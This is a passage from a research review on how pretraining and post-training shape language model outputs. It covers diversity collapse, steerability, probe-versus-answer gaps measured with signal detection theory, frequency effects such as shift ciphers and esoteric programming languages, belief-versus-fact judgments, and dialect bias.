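A model with less varied predictions can also be a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied how much the pretraining loss concentrated probability on the correct token. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, where losing variety matters less because a question has one right answer, the models pretrained to concentrate probability did better than those pretrained to spread it out.

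Losing diversity matters more for contested questions. The Think model lost 78% of its semantic diversity on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes questions about values. Karouzos and colleagues measured this loss but could not tell which views, if any, had disappeared. A model might still express two opposing views in less varied terms, or express only one of them in many ways.

### Changed defaults and lost steerability

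The formula for the optimum treats each prompt separately, so it doesn't predict how a model will respond to prompts outside the training data. Instructions to take the other side are often missing from that data. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to favour one side also makes it worse at following those instructions.

The researchers used CDEval, a set of questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. Each question has two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The researchers trained twelve separate copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, one towards each end of each dimension. They tested the copies on questions left out of training, which included every question about work or family.

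Dierking and colleagues measured default collapse and steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt specifies none. Steerability is the model's ability to adopt a perspective when told to, and a question counted as steerable only if the model followed instructions in both directions. A model can have a collapsed default and still be fully steerable. For example, it may recommend a detailed itinerary by default but leave the trip open when a user asks for that.

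Under supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all held-out questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even when the original model had favored the other side. With more training, they became harder to steer, until they often chose the trained side whatever the instruction. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, and weakening the KL penalty made the models harder to steer.

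A model might fail to follow the instruction because it can't tell which answer fits the requested perspective, or because it can tell but doesn't give that answer. To find out which, the researchers described one perspective and asked the model which of the two answers expressed it. Training the model to produce one side had damaged its ability to recognise the other, and this ability declined at about the same rate as steerability. On most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching answer.

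Much of the loss was easy to reverse in Llama-3.1. Fine-tuning the final models only on recognition questions raised both recognition and steerability from near zero to above 90% after a small number of updates, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. This quick recovery suggests that the models still had some information about the other side, which fits with evidence from probes that representations can survive post-training. It does not prove that the loss of recognition caused the loss of steerability, because the two kinds of question had similar wording and practice on one may have directly helped with the other.

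The multiple-choice scores probably overstate the loss. Some models that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too. The scores also compare only the probabilities of the letters A and B, which together made up less than 40% of the total probability in most of the RLHF runs.

The researchers ran each setting once and deliberately trained on one-sided data. A commercial model learns from many objectives at once, and some of its training may reward following a user's stated perspective. The experiment shows that narrow training can damage steerability, but it doesn't show how much steerability deployed models have lost.

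### Models that are too diverse

A model's answers can also be too diverse, for example if it picks among five answers to a survey question equally often when 80% of people choose the same one. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) therefore calculated how often two answers to the same question would match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

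In a test of four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, three were too uniform on all three large opinion surveys, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth model's ratio was close to 1. On programming problems, using a measure of similarity instead of exact matches, two Gemma models were too uniform and two Qwen models were too diverse. Low diversity is therefore common after post-training but not universal.

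The researchers then fine-tuned the models on real people's answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median ratio was within 10% of 1 for every model and survey. On the programming problems, all four models also moved closer to the human level of diversity, some by becoming less diverse. Small amounts of data could make the ratio worse. For the model that had started closest to 1, it rose to 2.22 on one survey before recovering.

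Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the model's match rate differs from the human rate by at most √KL, where KL is the divergence of the model's answers from people's. When KL is 0.01 nats, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning lowers this divergence when its examples come from the people whose variety the model should match, so enough good examples must eventually correct the model's diversity.

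This appears to contradict Springer and colleagues, who found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. The two results are consistent if fine-tuning moves a model towards the diversity of its examples. Skobelev and colleagues used answers from thousands of people, while Springer and colleagues used a standard instruction dataset with a narrower range. The proof also does not guarantee diversity after preference training, because more preference data brings a model closer to an optimum that may be narrow.

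A model's answers can be as diverse as people's even when its most common answer differs from theirs. If 70% of people say yes and 70% of the model's answers are no, the ratio of the model's diversity to people's is exactly 1.

### Prompts, rewards and annotations that restore variety

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. *Verbalized Sampling* recommends asking for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. The most typical response to this request is a varied list, so a bias towards typical text reduces diversity less. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models tended to benefit more.

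Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use cannot fix the loss of diversity alone, but their evidence comes from switching off Think's reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks without restoring diversity. They did not ask for several answers at once. Springer and colleagues did, and found that it narrowed the gap between post-trained and base models without closing it. Prompting can evidently recover some of the lost variety, but not all of it.

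Developers can also change the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a bonus for good answers that the base model rarely gives, just large enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. If the base model gives two correct solutions with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and β = 10, the rarer one needs an extra reward of ln 9 ÷ 10, or about 0.22. In the paper's tests on language models and models that design molecules, the bonus increased diversity without lowering quality.

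Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in the current batch. In a grid game with four equally good regions, ordinary reinforcement learning settled mostly on one, while the modified version covered all four. The method depends on deciding when two answers count as the same, which is easy for squares on a grid but harder for essays.

Neither method lets a developer choose how often each perspective appears. To allow this, Dierking and colleagues add a second penalty to the RLHF objective, equal to (1/η) times the KL divergence between the model's mix of perspectives and a chosen target. A smaller η keeps the model closer to the target. In the example with two stances and a reward gap of 0.1, with an even split as the target and η set to 10, the favoured stance never exceeds 73%, however large β becomes. Without the second penalty, it would approach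 100% as β grows. The proportions of different answers within each stance are the same as under ordinary RLHF.

In practice, the method needs somebody to choose the target mix of stances and a language model to judge which stance each answer takes. The researchers match the mix across many prompts instead of for each one. They have tested the method in only two settings. In both, it trained a model to favour one side of one value dimension while moving its answers on another dimension closer to the target mix.

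Springer and colleagues had a language model label passages of pretraining text with short tags for features such as topic, location and characters, and placed each passage's tags before it. In pretraining, their models learned to predict the tags and then the text. The example responses used in fine-tuning also had tags, but the researchers excluded nearly all of these tags from the loss. The model therefore learned to write a good response for given tags, while its choice of tags stayed close to what it had learned in pretraining. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes some tags, perhaps Baghdad and a character's name, and then a story to fit them.

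At 2.5 billion parameters, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the diversity score for stories from 8.56 to 6.88. The model trained with tags scored 8.30, recovering about 85% of the loss, and its average score on standard benchmarks was almost the same as the ordinary model's. When it wrote stories without tags, its diversity fell to 7.01, so most of the variety came from choosing tags first. In the 1-billion-parameter version, using tags only in fine-tuning gave about 40% of the improvement that came from using them in both pretraining and fine-tuning, so the method is less effective when added to an existing model.

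## Distinctions a model represents but does not express

Llama-3.1 recovered quickly from Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training, which suggests that a model may still represent a distinction missing from its output. Researchers check for this by comparing a model's answers with its probabilities and internal states.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human judgment, separates two causes of wrong answers. A person may be unable to tell the cases apart, or may favor one answer too often.

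Suppose a model reads many dinner scenes and scores each by the log probability of answering "upset" minus that of answering "fine". The scores average 0 when the friend is unbothered and 1 when the friend is hurt. In both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, here 1. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the averages to the threshold above which the model answers "upset".

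With a threshold of 0.5, c is 0, and the model answers "upset" for 69% of hurt friends and 31% of unbothered ones. With a threshold of 3, c is 2.5, and those rates fall to 2.3% and 0.1%. If the two kinds of scene are equally common, accuracy drops from 69% to 51%, barely better than guessing, even though d′ is still 1.

One can also calculate sensitivity without knowing the threshold:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

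AUC is the probability that a random hurt friend gets a higher score than a random unbothered one, and z converts this probability into standard deviations. An AUC of 76% gives a d′ of 1, and 50% gives 0. If hurt friends tend to get lower scores than unbothered ones, d′ is negative. A bias cannot cause this, because adding the same amount to every score leaves their order unchanged. Apart from bad luck in a small sample, a negative d′ means that something in the scenes lowers the scores of hurt friends relative to unbothered ones.

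### Asking a model and measuring its probabilities

In 2023, Hu and Levy tested how much asking a model questions understates the distinctions its probabilities show. They used four tasks and six models, the largest of which were versions of GPT-3.5. In one task, the model had to prefer "The archer released the arrow" to "The archer released the interview". Comparing the probabilities of the two endings nearly always worked at least as well as asking the model which was more likely. The two methods agreed less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from next-word prediction.

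Song and colleagues found that larger models did better when asked, but they found no sign that a model's answers draw on special access to its own probabilities. The answers predicted those probabilities no better than they predicted the probabilities of a very similar model.

Sometimes a model fails to express a distinction it represents only because its decision threshold is in the wrong place. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whether the conclusion followed from the premises in each of 1,200 logic problems. The model always answered "yes", which was right half the time. Yet its log-odds for "yes" ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89, and a linear probe reached 0.96. Moving the threshold to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.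 Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it centred the log-odds on the existing threshold.

The probe partly detected how plausible the conclusion sounded, since a probe still reached 0.82 when the researchers removed the premises. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own log-odds. Villuri and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

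One suggested approach is to compare the model's answers, its log-odds and a probe. If the log-odds rank the cases well but the answers don't distinguish them, the threshold is wrong. If only the probe separates the cases, the model has the information but its output doesn't use it. If neither the log-odds nor the probe separates them, there is no evidence that the model has the information in a linearly readable form. This happened when the small model had to work out where an ant ended up after four to six moves on a grid. The log-odds reached an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

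A new threshold doesn't help when the model ranks the conclusions in the wrong order. When the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters, a 4-billion-parameter model's log-odds had an AUC of 0.03 in one version, which means the ranking was almost perfectly backwards.

### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock found a similar reversal in a more natural task. He asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a person or an AI had written each of 641 German texts. The texts were chat messages cut to 25 words, passages from local newspaper articles and summaries of textbook chapters. Each text's score was the log probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), so d′ is positive if AI texts tend to score higher than human ones. Laubrock also trained linear probes on the models' internal states at the end of the prompt, where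 the models predict the answer.

The table gives the median d′ of the probes and the range of d′ for the models' own answers.

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper passages | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

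The probes separated AI text from human text well, but most of the models' answers were near or below chance. At the lowest value, −1.01, a random AI text scored higher than a random human text only about 24% of the time. Someone who saw only the chosen answers might have attributed the poor results to a simple bias, because in 23 of 36 cases a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

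A classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well as the probes, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chats. The models' representation of authorship may therefore be little more than a representation of the words.

With the same prompt, post-training lowered sensitivity in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall across the six model families was 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). It was 0.29 when Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt, but only 8 of the 18 individual comparisons showed a fall with all three versions. For models with intermediate checkpoints, most of the change came during supervised fine-tuning.

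In the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI writing, although the human messages contained more of both. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype that AI prose is formal. Sixteen labelled examples in the prompt usually improved the answers of both base and post-trained models, but did not close the gap between them.

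Post-training also changed how the models used information about the criterion. When a prompt raises the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge would raise every score by ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The base models raised their scores by 6 to 51% of this amount. Five of the six post-trained models raised theirs too much, by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

These failures probably don't extend to the best current models. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether 72 models could tell if a person or an AI had written a document's prose. Accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These results are not directly comparable with Laubrock's, because Desai and colleagues used much longer documents and had the models list their evidence before answering. Laubrock's findings are better evidence of how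 a model can represent a distinction without expressing it in its answers than of how well AI detects AI writing today.

### Swapping layers and internal states

A base model and its fine-tuned version have the same design, so researchers can join the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other, a method called model stitching. Laubrock did this with Apertus and OLMo 2, using the textbook summaries.

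Supervised fine-tuning lowered Apertus's d′ from 0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, fine-tuning lowered d′ from −0.12 to −0.50, and replacing only the first six base layers with fine-tuned ones produced the full drop. The changed weights in the early layers could therefore cause the drop. But some hybrids scored higher or lower than both of their source models, so combining layers this way doesn't establish where the original models compute the difference.

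Activation patching is more selective, replacing one model's internal states with another's at chosen tokens and a chosen layer. In these models, a token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. So when the question follows the text, information about the text must reach the answer through the tokens after the text, which contain the question and a cue for the answer.

At layer 16, replacing the fine-tuned models' states for the text with the base models' states had little effect, but replacing their states for the tokens after the text raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41 in Apertus and from −0.50 to 0.04 in OLMo 2. So by the middle of the network, the effect of fine-tuning lay in what the model had taken from the text when processing the question. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states for the text also accounted for part of the difference, so fine-tuning had somewhat changed the representation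 of the text.

### Negated statements

Post-training can also correct a model's answers. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models separated true from false statements perfectly, giving the test's maximum d′ of 4.54. The table gives the d′ of the answers.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
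| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Four base models answered poorly, and post-training greatly improved all four. The two Gemma base models rarely gave either of the expected answers, so their scores are less reliable. Post-training made little difference on ordinary statements about various facts, where the base models' answers were already almost as accurate as the probes.

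Laubrock takes the perfect probe scores to mean that every base model had combined the fact with the negation. But every statement in this test was negated, so a probe could score perfectly by reading whether the city and country match and reversing the result. In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on the same kind of statements without "not" scored false negated statements higher on average than true ones, with d′ values of −1.28 and −1.43. These models clearly represented the match, but may not have represented the truth of the whole statement. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ for the same kind of probe was positive in both models.

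At layer 16, patching in the fine-tuned models' states for the tokens after the statement was enough to correct both base models' answers. But at layer 12 of OLMo 2, the states for the statement itself accounted for 82% of the improvement, compared with at most 23% at any layer in Apertus. Fine-tuning therefore changed both how OLMo 2 represented negated statements and how it used that representation to answer.

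### Two thousand labelled examples

The fine-tuning data may explain why one judgment got worse and the other better. Laubrock ran a keyword search on the conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 and found 2,685 requests to judge whether something was true, but none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. Such a search can miss requests with unusual wording, and a correlation across two judgments is weak evidence, so Laubrock also ran a training experiment.

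The experiment fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or with about 2,000 judgments of who had written a German news text. These judgments had either correct or random labels. The table gives the d′ of the resulting models' answers, averaged over three training runs.

| Test texts | No added judgments | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
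| Local newspaper passages | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Fine-tuning on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on news and textbook summaries but made them worse than chance on chats, apparently because some features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. A probe trained on news in the original base model also ranked the chats backwards. The fine-tuned model's scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the probe's scores, compared with 0.04 after training on random labels.

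The internal states still contained the information needed to judge the chats correctly. A probe trained on the chats had a d′ of 1.32 in the model fine-tuned with correct labels, about the same as before fine-tuning. So 2,000 accurate examples taught the model to use a signal it already represented, even on texts where that signal led to the wrong answer. A developer who tested the model only on news would have concluded that the problem was solved.

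In another version, Laubrock labelled the more formal texts as AI, whoever had written them. This improved the answers on textbook summaries, where the AI texts really were more formal. But fine-tuning without any added judgments did not reproduce the official OLMo 2 model's fall in sensitivity. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can set the direction of an answer, but it does not show that such data caused the original decline.

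### Information that the model never uses

A probe learns to extract a property from a language model's representations, but the model itself may not extract it. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could score highly on properties that a model did not need for its task. In that case, a gap between the probe's score and the model's answers does little to explain why the model answered badly.

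Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a probe may also have memorised its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) proposes training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, which it can learn only by memorising. A trustworthy probe should do much better on the real labels. Laubrock's authorship probes passed a similar test, performing at chance when the labels were shuffled. This rules out memorisation but doesn't show that the models use what the probes found.

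To test whether a model uses a distinction it represents, researchers have to change its internal states. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from them and measures how much the model's performance on its main task changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) split the internal states of Gemma-2-9B into many separate features and studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The probe therefore relied partly on information that had little effect on the output.

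The size of this gap depends on the model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method could recover a concept's broader category from the internal states of all four models tested. Editing those states along the directions the method used substantially changed the predictions of two Llama models but often had only a weak effect on those of Qwen3 14B.

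Interventions can also mislead, because pushing an internal state in some direction may change the answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. When Laubrock pushed the states at the answer position from "human" towards "AI", the effects largely repeated differences already visible in the answers, so they added no independent evidence. Laubrock therefore bases the claim about post-training on stitching and patching. But by layer 16, the states of the tokens after the text already contain information from it, so patching them shows where the difference between two models lies at that layer, but not which earlier computation produced it.

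## Tests of deployed models whose training text is secret

Laubrock could swap layers and internal states because the developers of those models had published their parameters. For many of the most widely used models, outsiders can only send prompts and read the answers. Other developers publish a model's parameters but not its training text, so researchers can probe the model but cannot count what is in that text. In both cases, researchers have to infer what causes a model's errors by predicting which errors a particular cause would produce, looking for them and trying to rule out other causes. They use stand-ins for the secret text, such as word counts from C4 or probabilities from GPT-2.

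### Probable answers to questions with one right answer

The best-known work of this kind first appeared as *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). In the published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues predict that a model trained on next-token prediction will be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

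P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

In decoding a cipher, the first factor is how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second is how probable the answer is as ordinary text. A perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every wrong answer, so the second would not matter. A real model's estimates are noisy, so several answers remain possible and the more probable text has an advantage.

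The rot-13 cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. When GPT-4 decoded a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons", it wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose that, in the model's estimate, the coded letters favour "chanted" by 20 to 1, but the rest of the sentence favours "changed" by 50 to 1. Combined, these give odds of 2.5 to 1 for "changed". If the model read the letters more accurately, so that they favoured "chanted" by 1,000 to 1, it would give "chanted" a probability of about 95%. A better model can therefore make fewer of these errors while preferring probable text just as much.

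McCoy and colleagues also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, and that the probability of the input would matter less. They tested five models on 11 tasks. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | What varied | Accuracy, likely or common | Accuracy, unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
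| Swapping "a" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Writing a sentence in rot-13 | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Frequency of the variant | 42% | 23% |

The comparison between ciphers is the most convincing, because a shift of 12 is no harder to decode than a shift of 13 but is over 100 times rarer online. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and fewer than 3% of those with any other shift. When it failed, it often wrote a familiar quotation. It decoded one message with a shift of 10 as "To be or not to be", as one would expect if it got almost no information from the letters and its answer depended on how probable the text was.

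These results don't single out next-token prediction as the cause. McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models text to favour probable word sequences, and any system that learns from statistics to do better on common tasks. They also left post-training out of their analysis.

### Reasoning models

Later in 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports that o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

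In the first tests, the accuracy gap between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, the rarer task, with 99.9%, though it used far more tokens for the second letters. But scores near 100% can hide a difference in difficulty. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", o1 did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

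The researchers suggest that this may happen because producing any text, including the reasoning, favours probable wording, or because o1 prefers lines of reasoning that end in a plausible answer. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024), which also used ciphers, found that accuracy generally fell as the shift grew. This suggests that small errors accumulate over the reasoning steps, since a model that relied purely on memory would do well at a shift of 13 and badly at others.

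Models from 2026 do much better than GPT-4 and its contemporaries on some simple tasks, and many of their remaining errors look different. The older models were often most accurate when a list had a round number of words, and round numbers are common in text. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a typical frontier model counted almost perfectly up to 317 items, then started to fail within a narrow range of lengths. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors on one version of the test, which looks more like a slip in counting the hundreds than a preference for common numbers.

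Some 2026 results go against the preference for probable text. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) found that leading models do especially badly at copying strings with many repeated parts, even though a long run of one letter, for example, is much more predictable than a random string and so should be easier to copy. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 with its reasoning switched off returned empty output for 112 repetitive strings but for no random ones. This is probably because models have trouble keeping their place when the surrounding text is identical, a problem with how transformers copy that would remain whatever text they were trained on.

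### Rare programming languages

Rare tasks can still be very hard for recent models. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 80 short programming problems to solve in each of several languages. The best models solved every problem in Python. In five obscure languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the language's documentation in the prompt and up to five rounds of feedback.

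Sharma and Chopra could not count these languages in the models' training text, so they counted projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Python had about 685,000 and Brainfuck 2,028. Among the rare languages, scores did not rise with the number of projects. The best score was 6.2% in Brainfuck, 11.2% in Befunge-98 (86 projects) and zero in Whitespace (125 projects). The inventors of the rare languages made them difficult on purpose, and Brainfuck has only eight commands. Python and Brainfuck therefore differ in both frequency and difficulty, so comparing them shows the effect of frequency less clearly than comparing two shift ciphers.

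The results were very different when models could use tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models edit files, run their programs as often as they liked and submit up to three solutions. GPT-5.4 then solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the languages. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it and Claude Opus 4.6 often wrote a Python program to generate the required code. When the researchers forbade this, the two models solved only 29 and 27 of the 80 Brainfuck problems.

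A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, solved 12 Brainfuck problems at first and 64 after the researchers gave it general-purpose Python code for building such generators. Its training had not changed, so a lack of Brainfuck examples in training cannot fully explain the first score.

### When errors follow frequency

Word frequency may not cause a model's errors even when they lean towards common words. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studied failures in open models, including Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. In 67% to 82% of these failures, a preference that did not depend on the question favoured the model's wrong answer, and this preference was correlated with word frequency. But removing the direction that encodes frequency from the final internal state corrected only 1.7% to 5.4% of the failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random change of the same size. Researchers without access to the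 internal states might well have blamed frequency for most of the failures.

Errors can also depend more on how plausible a finding sounds than on how well known it is. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings about policies. Models did worse on the counter-intuitive findings, but the number of citations did not predict accuracy. They were right only 39% of the time about a famous study of fines for parents who collect their children late from daycare.

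People make some of the same mistakes as language models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 142 people and 46 models on questions about everyday causes and effects. Questions that were hard for people tended to be hard for models too, even after the researchers accounted for word frequency. Models may have learned these errors from human writing, or the questions may be hard for any reasoner, so the errors alone are poor evidence about the training objective.

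Correct answers can be informative if a model could not have reached them by preferring familiar text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of invented languages to models without giving examples. Following the rules meant writing very unusual text. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. These results rule out the strongest claim, that models only reproduce superficial patterns, but they don't show how often models rely on such patterns in ordinary use.

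Researchers can also remove the evidence from a question and see which answer the model prefers. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) does this with coded messages that give no reason to choose one shift over another. If a model still favours certain shifts, it must already have had that preference. The method does not show whether pretraining or post-training produced it.

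### What someone believes and what is true

If a user says, "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", the right answer is yes, even if X is false. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a set of 13 tasks on belief, knowledge and fact that includes this question. Their 2025 study found that even capable models were more likely to deny that the user believed X when X was false.

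*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) repeated the test on ten models with public parameters, using 500 true claims, 500 false ones and 18 ways of stating a belief. Accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I believe", and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims. This reversal makes sense if models are judging the claim, because doubting a false claim is reasonable.

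Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but default to a different one. However, the right answer to every question was "yes", so a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. The instruction not to check facts may partly have made the models more willing to say yes, without making them better at telling what the user believes. Adding questions such as "Do I not believe that X?", which Nguyen and Salim suggest for future work, would help to separate these two effects.

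Post-training is a plausible cause, because developers reward models for correcting false claims. But the corpus could have the same effect if people usually repeat false claims to refute them. One could test this by giving the questions to Olmo 3's base model and its post-trained checkpoints. If the gap first appeared during fine-tuning, that would suggest post-training caused it. If the base model already had the gap, one could check whether it was larger for claims that the public corpus often refutes.

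The training objective might also be responsible. People rarely ask whether they hold a view they have just stated, so learning to answer this correctly hardly reduces the loss. One could test this explanation by training a model on the same text but giving more weight to passages that separate a person's belief from the facts. If the gap closed, the text already contained the evidence, and the original objective gave it too little weight.

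### Judgments of speakers by dialect

Sociolinguists sometimes play listeners the same message in two accents or languages and ask what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this test to language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), using texts in African American Language and mainstream English. In one version of the test, the paired texts had the same meaning. Models associated the African American Language texts with more negative traits, although the prompts did not mention race.

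*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model on 2,019 tweets in the dialect and their mainstream translations. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated the tweets separately, they gave the mainstream versions higher scores for positive traits and lower scores for negative ones. The difference was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations for how articulate the tweets seemed, a medium-sized effect, and below 0.2 for determination.

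The models were generally more biased when given both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's effects grew by 52% on average. Testing one text at a time would therefore understate the bias in uses such as ranking job applicants. Kondapally and colleagues also conclude that naming the dialect increases the bias, but this applied mainly to side-by-side comparisons. When the models rated tweets separately, two of the three were less biased with the dialect labels than without them.

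Paid workers wrote the mainstream translations and may have standardized slang and spelling as well as dialect, so some of the difference in scores could reflect informality rather than dialect. Adding equally informal tweets in mainstream English would show how much.

The corpus could cause this bias in two ways. Open corpora contain very little of the dialect, so models may rate it poorly because it is unfamiliar. Or the text may contain people's prejudices about the dialect's speakers, and next-token prediction rewards a model for learning them. One could separate these explanations by testing a dialect that is just as rare in the corpus but carries little stigma. Similarly low ratings would suggest unfamiliarity, and higher ones would suggest prejudice.

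In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model tested still associated African Americans with unfavourable traits when the prompt named the group, contrary to the common assumption that post-training removes open prejudice and leaves the hidden kind. Kondapally and colleagues also reject this assumption, but all three of their models had already gone through post-training, which may have reduced an even larger bias. Checking this would require a comparison with the base models. Even training aimed directly at the bias did not reliably remove it. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to give each dialect tweet the score it had given the mainstream version, the gap shrank for some traits and widened for others.

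### Similar answers from different companies' models

Jiang and colleagues argue in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models from different developers give much the same answers to open-ended requests. In their main example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found one dominant metaphor for time and many rare ones. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers they collected from 15 newer models. In answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics.

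Schaeffer and colleagues also question how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study treated a similarity in meaning above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum, as a sign of convergence. Its baseline was answers to unrelated prompts, which typically have a similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt resemble each other simply because they share a topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 even when the two answers expressed different ideas. In the original study, 61.2% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated prompts implied.

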